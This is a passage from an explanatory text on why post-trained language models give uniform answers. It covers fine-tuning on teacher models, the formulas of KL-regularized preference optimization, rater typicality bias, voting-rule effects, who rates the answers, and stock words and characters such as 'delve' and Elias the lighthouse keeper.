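In an August 2026 study, Fortier and colleagues traced the sameness further back, to the base model. They started with the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and measured how similar each model's answers were after every post-training stage of Olmo 3 and a second open family, Tülu 3. For most requests, the average similarity was already above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages raised it only modestly. Given Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis, a score of about 0.7 is weak evidence of convergence. But the comparison does show that the later stages changed little, and that the requests with the most uniform answers after supervised fine-tuning stayed the most uniform to the end.

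The more informative experiments used metaphors. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test. One image still dominated the tuned model's metaphors for four of the five topics, a pattern it cannot have learned from the examples.

They then added one metaphor for each topic and retrained the model. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it was the sixth most common, its share reached at most 12%. When the added metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers.

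Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their follow-up suggests a weaker conclusion, because the model did learn the implausible image for time once they repeated the example five to seven times. Commercial datasets can contain millions of examples, and if a few teacher models wrote most of them, the same images and phrases could easily recur far more often than that.

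The researchers also tested base models without any tuning. When Llama 3.1 was given a line announcing a metaphor and then asked to complete "time is", it produced varied metaphors, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same prompt, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. So a hint that an assistant was speaking was enough to make the base model's metaphors uniform.

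Part of Olmo 3's 62% loss at supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from training a model to behave as an assistant at all, whoever wrote the examples. But pretraining does not determine which answer becomes most common. With the same friendly opening, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 used a thief rather than a river in 85% and 76% of their metaphors, whereas most finished chatbots use the river more often. It seems that pretraining supplies a short list of likely images, and that later training and the wording of the prompt affect which one dominates.

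The base models may also have been affected by post-training, through chatbot-written text in their pretraining data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged so readily because its pretraining text contained more material in the style of a tuned model. They did not examine any model's pretraining data, so they could not separate old human clichés from text written by earlier chatbots.

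### When models are too varied

The opposite problem also exists. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with the particular group of people whose answers they were supposed to reproduce. Their measure is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which they call a collision. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

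C = p₁² + p₂² + …

and the collision ratio is the model's C divided by the people's C. Say people split evenly between yes and no, while a model says yes 90% of the time. The people's C is 0.5 and the model's is 0.82, which gives a ratio of 1.64, so the model is too repetitive. If the people were the ones who split 90 to 10 and the model split evenly, the ratio would be 0.61, and the model would be too varied.

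Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large social surveys. Before any further training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they counted similar program structures as partial collisions, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, on both sides of the human level of 1. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers then moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

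There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Skobelev and colleagues proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.04, for instance, the gap is at most 0.2. A model that imitates its source closely enough must therefore be nearly as varied or as repetitive as the source.

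So supervised fine-tuning does not inherently make a model less varied. Its effect depends on whom the model imitates and how varied the model already was. This would explain why supervised fine-tuning on two teacher models cut Olmo 3's diversity so sharply, and why a broader mix partly restored it. However, the experiments used small models and short answers or programs. They also tested each model on the same task it was trained for, whereas a general chatbot has no single group of people to match.

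### How much blame preference optimization deserves

Preference optimization accounts for more of the loss of variety in one test than in the Olmo 3 figures. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, prompted models to choose between options with stated odds, such as 70% A and 30% B, and repeated each request 200 times. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the odds. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization increased the average error by about the same amount. It was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimization and 0.44 after the final reinforcement learning.

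Jang and colleagues also found that the error rose from 0.20 in the base version of a Mistral model to 0.45 in the tuned version, which its developer describes as tuned without RLHF. Further training on text that was not instructions did not make a Qwen model worse. Both results suggest that the cause is training on instructions in general, with preference optimization as one contributor. But picking A or B at fixed odds is very different from writing a story, so the Olmo 3 results are probably a better guide for questions of taste. On stories, contested topics and everyday requests, preference optimization directly removed between 2% and 11% of the base model's variety, and supervised fine-tuning removed between 49% and 75%.

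Those numbers may understate the effect of preferences, because the teacher models had already been through post-training. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 with RLHF before Olmo 3's developers used its answers as examples. A model that learns to imitate GPT-4 also learns to imitate whatever GPT-4's raters liked, but the stage-by-stage figures count the resulting loss of variety under supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has measured how much of the teachers' sameness came from their own preference training.

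Olmo 3's preference stage is also a poor stand-in for one that relies on human judgement. Most of its preference pairs come from Delta Learning, which takes one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as preferred. GPT models judged some of the others. Companies that train heavily on the choices of paid raters or users might see larger losses of variety at this stage, as Kirk and colleagues did with summaries, but the makers of the leading chatbots do not publish the model versions needed to check this.

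Current evidence suggests that preference optimization reduces variety but is probably not the largest direct cause, at least in writing. The clichés come from pretraining, and most of the visible sameness comes from training models to imitate a few tuned ones. A developer who dropped the preference stage but kept imitating other companies' chatbots would keep most of the sameness, including any that came from the preferences of those companies' raters.

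## How does maximizing an average preference score narrow output?

Olmo 3's preference stage removed little variety from stories, but the developers chose when to stop it. A short formula describes the best possible result of preference optimization, which training would reach if it ran to completion. When the KL penalty is weak, a model at that point would nearly always give one of a few answers, even if raters only slightly prefer them.

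### The mix of answers that scores best

For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) the probability that the tuned model gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the probabilities p that maximize

average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y)/q(y))

with both averages taken over the tuned model's own answers. The second average is the KL divergence from the reference model.

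Suppose training has found the best mix, and someone then moves a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. The benefit of adding probability to answer y is r(y) − β log(p(y)/q(y)), apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. If this benefit were larger for one answer than for another, moving probability towards it would raise the total, so the mix could not have been the best. The benefit must therefore be equal for all answers, and rearranging gives

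p(y) ∝ q(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The tuned model's odds between any two answers follow directly:

p(A)/p(B) = q(A)/q(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating a belief. The reference model is the starting belief about what to write, and the reward is the evidence. An answer the reference model would never give still has zero probability after the update, however much raters would have liked it.

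In the earlier example, the river metaphor scores 1 point higher than the pickpocket metaphor, and 73% of raters prefer it. If the reference model produces both equally often and β is 1, the tuned model also produces the river metaphor 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the river metaphor are e^10, or about 22,000 to one.

Much smaller gaps have the same effect when β is smaller still. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers a reward gap of 0.1 with β at 0.001, which it describes as a commonly used value. The odds are then e^100, or about 10^43 to one. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer one answer and 47.5% the other, so the model would virtually always give an answer that only a slight majority prefers. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the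 rewards, however, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

Equal rewards do not produce an even mix either. If two answers have the same reward, the exponential term is 1, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. For example, a model might give a common correct answer 30% of the time, a rare correct answer 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Training that rewards both correct answers equally and eliminates the wrong ones would raise them to about 94% and 6%. The rare answer becomes more frequent, but the common one is still 15 times as likely, because a reward for correctness alone does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

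A rare answer can overtake a common one only if its reward is higher, and then β determines which dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model gives the lower-rewarded answer about 6.7 times as often as the other. The two are equally likely in the best mix when β is about 0.13. At 0.15 the lower-rewarded answer is slightly more likely. At 0.1 the higher-rewarded answer is more likely, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Only a narrow range of β keeps both answers in regular use, and with many answers there is usually no value that does this for all of them.

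Korbak and Perez argue that the KL penalty prevents collapse. Their paper largely agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues' paper about the mathematics, although it seems to contradict that paper's title. Without a penalty, a model maximizes its average score by giving only the highest-scoring answer. With one, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, but a probability of one in 10^43 is effectively zero. In the ICLR 2026 version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, the abstract limits the claim to common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for correct answers.

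### Raters who prefer the familiar

So far the rewards have been arbitrary numbers. If raters tend to give higher scores to answers that were already common, training will narrow the output even among equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They base it on psychological findings that people like familiar things and often judge text that is easy to read as better or truer.

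Their model of a biased reward is

r(y) = true quality of y + α × log q(y)

Here q(y) serves as a measure of how typical the text is, since a model trained on a vast amount of writing gives higher probability to familiar text. The number α is the strength of the bias, and an α of zero means that raters judge only quality. Putting this reward into the formula for the best mix gives

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality of y/β)

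When several answers are equally good, the last term is the same for all of them, so only the power of q determines their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

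This is good evidence that raters favour predictable answers, but weaker evidence about why. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and clear writing is probably easier to predict. Some of α may therefore be a reward for quality that the correctness rating did not capture. Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four other preference datasets, and the models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 54% to 62% of the time. Those comparisons did not hold quality constant, and GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one dataset.

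Suppose a reference model tells three equally good jokes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the optimal probabilities are about 96.6%, 3.2% and 0.2%. The second and third jokes nearly disappear, even though raters preferred the first only because it was familiar.

The value of β here is only an example. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or fragment of a word). For an answer of L tokens, the average is the total divided by L, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(βL). If each joke is 20 tokens long, the exponent at β = 0.1 is about 1.3 instead of 6.7.

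| Equally good jokes, α = 0.57 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 0.1, α applied to the whole joke | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| β = 0.1, α applied per token, 20 tokens | 54.7% | 28.4% | 16.9% |
| β = 0.01, α applied per token, 20 tokens | 85.5% | 12.0% | 2.5% |

With the correction, typicality bias still narrows the output, but only mildly at β = 0.1 and hardly at all for answers of several hundred tokens. The narrowing is severe only if the penalty is much weaker. The bias is therefore a less certain explanation of mode collapse than the headline formula implies.

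The exponent also applies to exact texts, not ideas. If river metaphors make up half of a reference model's output, in fifty wordings of 1% each, and a single sentence about a thief makes up 30%, an exponent of 2 would make the thief sentence 18 times as common as all the river metaphors combined. If typicality bias works as the formula describes, it should favour stock phrases more than stock ideas.

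Developers now get many of their preference judgements from other models, so it matters whether AI judges have the same bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through training and used every version both to write very short stories and to judge them. The trained versions wrote more predictable stories, which were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 24% less in the other, as measured by a base model from the opposite family. Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which story was better, it raised their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point, although the data do not rule out a rise of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

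That result limits only the effect of training. One of the two base models may already have leaned slightly towards predictable stories, and Nik Khah and Bahreini cite an earlier finding by Wataoka and colleagues that AI judges score predictable text higher than people do. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that trained judges could not judge which story was more creative. One preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. If a developer used such a judge to reward creativity, the resulting model would have a different problem from a preference for the familiar, and probably a worse one.

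### From a majority to near unanimity

Narrowing does not require any bias in the raters. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly, the two formulas combine into

odds in the output = (odds among raters)^(1/β)

When 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds in favor of A are 1.5 to one. With β at 0.1, the odds that the model produces A rather than B are 1.5^10, or about 58 to one, so a 60:40 split among raters becomes about 98:2 in the output.

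| Raters preferring A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe an extreme case in which 51% of raters prefer one answer and there is no penalty. The model then scores highest by giving that answer every time. They call it "preference collapse" when the tuned model virtually ignores a minority preference.

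Their main argument is that the output matches the raters' split at β = 1 only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but the reference model gives A only 10% of the time and B 90%. At β = 1 the odds for A are 1.5 × 1/9, so A appears in 14% of the output. Lowering β to 0.1 raises A to about 86%, well above its support among raters. A strong penalty therefore preserves the reference model's imbalance, and weakening it too far exaggerates the majority preference.

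Xiao and colleagues also examined pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Preference collapse occurs under this condition. But they suspect that length partly explains the imbalance, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added word. A short reply and a long one can express the same opinion and still differ in probability by a factor of millions. A large difference in probability between two answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped producing answers with a particular view.

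A model's output should not always match its raters' preferences. If 40% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a sum, a model that matched them would give that wrong answer 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues apply their standard only to prompts without a single right answer, where the choice depends on opinion or taste.

### The style that nobody ranks first

With more than two answers, the winner need not be anyone's favourite. For example, a bland writing style can beat three bold ones. Suppose each bold style is the favourite of a third of the raters, and every rater ranks the bland style second and the other two bold styles tied for last.

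When raters compare the bland style with a bold one, only the bold style's fans choose it, so the bland style wins two-thirds of the time. Two bold styles tie, because each has its own fans and the remaining third of raters split evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these results exactly if the bland style scores log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the others. If the reference model produces all four styles equally often, the best mix weights the bland style at 2^(1/β) and each bold style at 1.

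| Style | First choice of | Average win rate | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | nobody | 67% | 40% | 99.7% |
| Each bold style | a third of raters | 44% | 20% | 0.1% |

A model tuned on these comparisons with β = 0.1 would write almost everything in the bland style, which no rater ranks first. With β = 1, the bland style would still be the most common, but the bold styles together would make up more than half of the output.

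This follows from a more general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When the reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

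The result covers the order of the scores but not the distances between them. It assumes unlimited data, random pairing of answers, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

Halpern and colleagues note a classic criticism of the Borda rule, that it can favour bland candidates over distinctive ones that some voters love and others hate. It can even reject a majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of raters rank a witty style first, a plain one second and a florid one third, while the other 40% rank plain first, florid second and witty third. Witty wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average win rate is 60%. Plain wins 40% of its comparisons with witty and all of those with florid, so its average is 70%. Plain therefore gets the higher score, and with β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities it makes up about 95% of the output.

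If the florid style had never been among the options, the witty style would have taken 98%. The winner can therefore depend on which other options raters saw, even ones that hardly anyone wants. In practice, the options are samples from a model, and many are near copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near copies can change the learned scores, even though that number depends on how the samples were generated, not on what people prefer.

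Developers often simplify the data by recording only which answer the majority preferred in each comparison. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Witty would then beat plain, as most raters prefer. But the bland style would still beat all three bold ones, and the labels would no longer show that a third of raters disagreed each time.

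Raters can disagree in ways that produce no single winner. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three styles in rotation, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. All three styles have the same average win rate, so they get equal scores, and the trained model produces them in the same proportions as the reference model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles among majority preferences become almost certain as the number of raters grows, provided that their preferences are of a general kind. Output narrows towards a compromise only if there is one that many people find acceptable, and for matters of style there probably is.

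### When a compromise is a good result

One could defend the bland style as the choice a fair-minded stranger would make. If the model has no information about who is asking, a bold style chosen at random pleases one reader in three, while the bland style is acceptable to everyone.

Whether the bland style is the right one depends on how much people like their second choice. If each reader's satisfaction is 1 for a favourite style, 0 for the two other bold styles and somewhere in between for the bland one, a bold style picked at random gives an average satisfaction of one-third. The bland style is better if it is worth 0.6 to everyone and worse if it is worth 0.2. The comparisons are identical in both cases, because raters record which answer they prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always find the answer with the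 highest average satisfaction, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the minority who qualify. If 80% of raters prefer an answer without it, then with β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the grant would appear in about one answer in a million. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that counting strong feelings in full could be dangerous, because a small group with extreme preferences could decide what everyone reads.

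In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derived a minimum for the mismatch between one reward shared by all raters and the reward that would suit a particular group of them. The minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls. They call this an impossibility result. One score unsurprisingly cannot suit people who disagree, so the size of the mismatch is more useful to know than its existence.

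In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated population, 80% of whom preferred positive reviews and 20% short ones. The tuned model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters, and a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size. Accuracy for the minority fell to 49%, no better than guessing, when the majority was twice as large, and only seven more points, to 42%, when it was ten times as large. The simulated groups had sharply different tastes, so real raters would probably show a smaller effect.

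To serve both groups, a developer would first have to know that they exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a proof by Qin and colleagues that different types of rater cannot be identified from choices between two answers, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three.

### How far real training follows the formula

All the worked examples assume that training finds the best possible mix, that the model can represent any set of probabilities, and that the reward model is accurate. Each assumption fails to some degree.

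Real reward models learn general patterns from a limited number of comparisons and apply them to new text, so they cannot score every answer independently. Their rankings can therefore differ from the Borda ranking and sometimes defy common sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a construction by Ge and colleagues in which every rater prefers one answer to another, yet the best-fitting reward model ranks the second higher. That model scores answers by a weighted sum of a few features, which makes it much simpler than a modern reward model.

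The typicality formula also assumes that the model used to measure what raters find familiar is the one training starts from. In practice, training usually starts from a fine-tuned model, while Zhang and colleagues used base models to measure familiarity. If the two models' most likely responses differ, typicality bias pulls the fine-tuned model towards the base model's most likely responses and may not narrow the output at first.

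Training also stops well before the best mix. If Olmo 3's preference stage had reached the results in the joke and style examples, it would have removed nearly all the variety in stories, not 9% or less. Stopping early does not necessarily protect variety, though, because the path can be narrower than the destination. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the odds between two answers change during training when the aim is simply to maximize the average reward. In their simplified model,

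rate of change of log(p(A)/p(B)) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

where a(A) is the amount by which A's reward exceeds the current average. Take again the two correct answers at 30% and 2%. They have equal rewards, so the value of a is the same for both, but the common answer gets 15 times the push because the model gives it 15 times as often. Its lead therefore grows, although the reward offers no reason for it to do so.

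Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as unavoidable under this objective, which is somewhat too strong. If all the answers have the same reward, their equation produces no push toward collapse. If some are worse, the push weakens as those disappear, so complete collapse onto one of several equally good answers could take an extremely long time. A KL penalty also works against collapse. But in a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard training algorithm settled mostly on one of them, even with a bonus for randomness.

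Kirk and colleagues' results fit the formula least well. They found that a stronger KL penalty made summaries of the same Reddit post less varied, whereas the formula predicts more variety. But they trained a neural network for a limited time with an imperfect reward model, and the derivations above don't cover that case.

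## Whose preferences do the tuned models reflect?

The formulas above amplify whatever preferences developers feed into them. Those preferences come from paid raters, from users, from rules that companies write, and increasingly from other models that judge answers or supply examples. A style that survives training may therefore be what most readers like, what a few dozen contractors liked, what a company asked for, or a by-product that no one involved would have chosen. Hiring different raters would change a style that contractors liked, but would do little about one that no rater favoured.

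### Who the paid raters are

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a survey of their backgrounds, in which 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Only 19 people answered a satisfaction survey sent at the same time, so 22% probably means about four people.

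Other early projects drew on quite different groups. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. DeepMind's raters for the chatbot in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were White. These surveys don't show whether the differences between groups changed the models' prose.

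Companies have since told the public less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). The companies mostly explained the format of the rating task, such as whether raters compared two answers or edited one. They gave few details about how they selected and trained raters, or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Their recent documents were the least open about human feedback.

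Users also supply preferences when they choose between two replies or click a thumbs-up. They judge answers to their own questions, so they know better than a contractor what they wanted. But the people who vote may not be typical users, and a vote records only whether a reply pleased someone at that moment. Outsiders know little about who votes or how much weight companies give the votes.

### How much it matters who rates

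*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested whether ratings from different people produce different models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers that an unfiltered chatbot had given to prompts about gender, scoring each answer for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings.

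Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People in their fifties rated them about 41% less helpful than the youngest adults did. These percentages appear to be differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not in average scores.

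Ali and colleagues then tuned seven small models separately on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models tuned on liberals' ratings wrote answers that scored almost 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White participants' ratings outscored those tuned on Black participants' ratings by a similar margin. Models tuned on women's ratings wrote answers that scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models tuned on men's. In each comparison, the models that scored better were tuned on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly.

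How the researchers handled disagreement seems to have mattered more than whose ratings they used. Tuning on every individual rating cut toxicity by about 24 points compared with an untuned model. Tuning on the majority's rating of each answer cut it by 16 points, and tuning only on answers whose raters all agreed cut it by 4. The 8-point gap between the first two methods is more than twice the gap between men's and women's ratings. Majority voting leaves fewer training examples than using every rating, which could explain part of the difference, but averaging also leaves one example per answer and cut toxicity by 23 points.

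Raters within a group also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44. A rater's sex or politics is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how that person will rate a given answer. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters can change a model's manner, but the changes were modest. It covered toxicity and empathy, and people may divide differently over metaphors or sentence rhythm. GPT-4o mini scored the tuned models, so the results also depend partly on one company's model.

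### Which opinions the models match

The best-known study of whose views models express is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues. It compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans with the public's answers. One question was about what priority the federal government should give to increased spending on education. About 54% of people called it a top priority, 34% said it was important but not a top priority, and the rest gave it less weight. A model that always answers "a top priority" agrees with the majority but never expresses the other views.

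*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that Santurkar and colleagues found that fine-tuned models lean left, a result that concerns the models of 2023. Jo ran a newer but much smaller test, using 1,506 of the Pew questions and a single chat model with one billion parameters. The average distance between the model's spread of answers and the public's was 0.22. Adjusting the temperature, which does not change the answer a model favours, reduced the distance to 0.17, so nearly a quarter of the mismatch came from misplaced confidence rather than from favouring the wrong answers.

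Political lean and lack of variety are therefore separate problems, although both show up as mismatch when a model's answers are compared with poll results. A perfectly centrist model could still give every user the same answer.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the model it tested matched the opinions of most countries poorly. The model's answers were closest to the most recent wave of surveys, and the paper suggests that this may be because present-day raters gave the feedback. That is plausible, but much of the text used in pretraining is also recent. Researchers would have to compare base models with their tuned versions to separate the two explanations. Opinions on public policy are also only loosely connected to taste in prose, so these results don't show whose style a model has adopted.

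### Twenty-five raters for each answer

The rating study in *Artificial Hivemind* is closer to questions of taste. Jiang and colleagues used 50 of their open-ended requests. For each request, they had 25 people rate each of 15 answers on a five-point scale and 25 people compare the answers in each of 10 pairs. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

Preference datasets usually have few judgements per item. HelpSteer3, a recent one, typically has about three. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, so many close calls will look settled. Their majority will favour B 35% of the time. With 25 raters, the majority will favour B only about 15% of the time, and the size of the split will be visible.

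Jiang and colleagues found that raters were often split. For some pairs of answers, the votes were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. They then compared people's average judgements with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. All three kinds of score matched people's judgements noticeably less well when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training then favours one of those answers for no good reason.

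Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect reward model. Answers of similar quality get similar average ratings, and the remaining differences depend more on which 25 people took part, so any score would predict them less well. A fairer benchmark would be how well the average rating from half the raters predicts the average from the other half on the same answers. If the raters predicted each other much better than the reward models predicted them, the problem would be in the models.

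Optimization can greatly magnify a small gap in reward model scores. If raters were evenly divided between two styles and the reward model's error decided which scored higher, the tuned model may strongly favor a style that the raters as a group did not prefer.

### "Delve"

The word "delve" became perhaps the best-known sign of machine-written prose. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" was about 68 times as common in 2024 as in 2020. A popular explanation, which Alex Hern discussed in the *Guardian* in 2024, is that companies hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common, and that the models picked up the raters' English.

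Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for "delve" and 20 similar words in a collection of texts from many national varieties of English. They did not find the words especially common in any variety. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the collection has about a million words for most varieties, and in 2020 "delve" appeared less than once per million words even in PubMed abstracts. A word that rare could easily be missing from a variety's sample even if that variety uses it several times as often as the others.

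Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between two versions of an abstract, one of which contained at least three of the 21 words. Participants showed no clear preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other version. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had already learned to associate the word with ChatGPT. If so, the experiment came too late to show what raters thought of "delve" when companies trained the early chatbots.

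A larger experiment followed in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). Juzek and Ward compared the base and tuned versions of a small Llama model and listed the words that the tuned version used more. "Underscore" rose from about 4 uses per million words to 125. They then recruited 400 people from countries where companies often hire raters, nine-tenths of them from Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the listed words they contained. They left out "delve" and the other notorious words to avoid the earlier problem. Participants chose the abstract with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

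The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. They call the preference highly significant, which assumes that all 4,039 judgements are independent, but each person judged up to 20 pairs and many people judged the same pairs. Their second analysis allows for this and gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The margin of error is therefore about 3 points either way, a range that includes an even split. The significance they report for that analysis shows only that the figure differs from zero, not from 50%.

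Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the overuse. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best mix turns a 52.4% preference into about 72% of the output. That multiplies the odds of the wordier abstract by 2.6, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as common. The comparison is rough because the raters judged whole abstracts, not single words, and a weaker penalty would have a larger effect. "Nuanced" is harder to explain. Its use increased more than 80-fold, the most of any word, yet raters chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", perhaps because they had come to recognize that word too.

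The experiment also can't show that the preference comes from regional English, because it had no raters from other regions. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have sped up an existing change. Alternatively, hurried raters from any region may treat certain words as signs of quality.

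Preference training may not be the main source of these words. The tuned Llama model had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which Juzek and Ward set aside because they knew of no evidence that it causes overuse. That assumption now looks doubtful, given how much variety this kind of training removed from Olmo 3. "Delve" may reflect the taste of a small group of contractors, but nobody has shown that it does, and the claim about Nigerian English has the least support.

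### The lighthouse keeper

The names Elias and Elara, which were so common in the fiction that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, are part of a larger pattern. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. Just over half of the 20,000 stories had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had someone called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3%. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) reports that one such character has since appeared in self-published books on Amazon.

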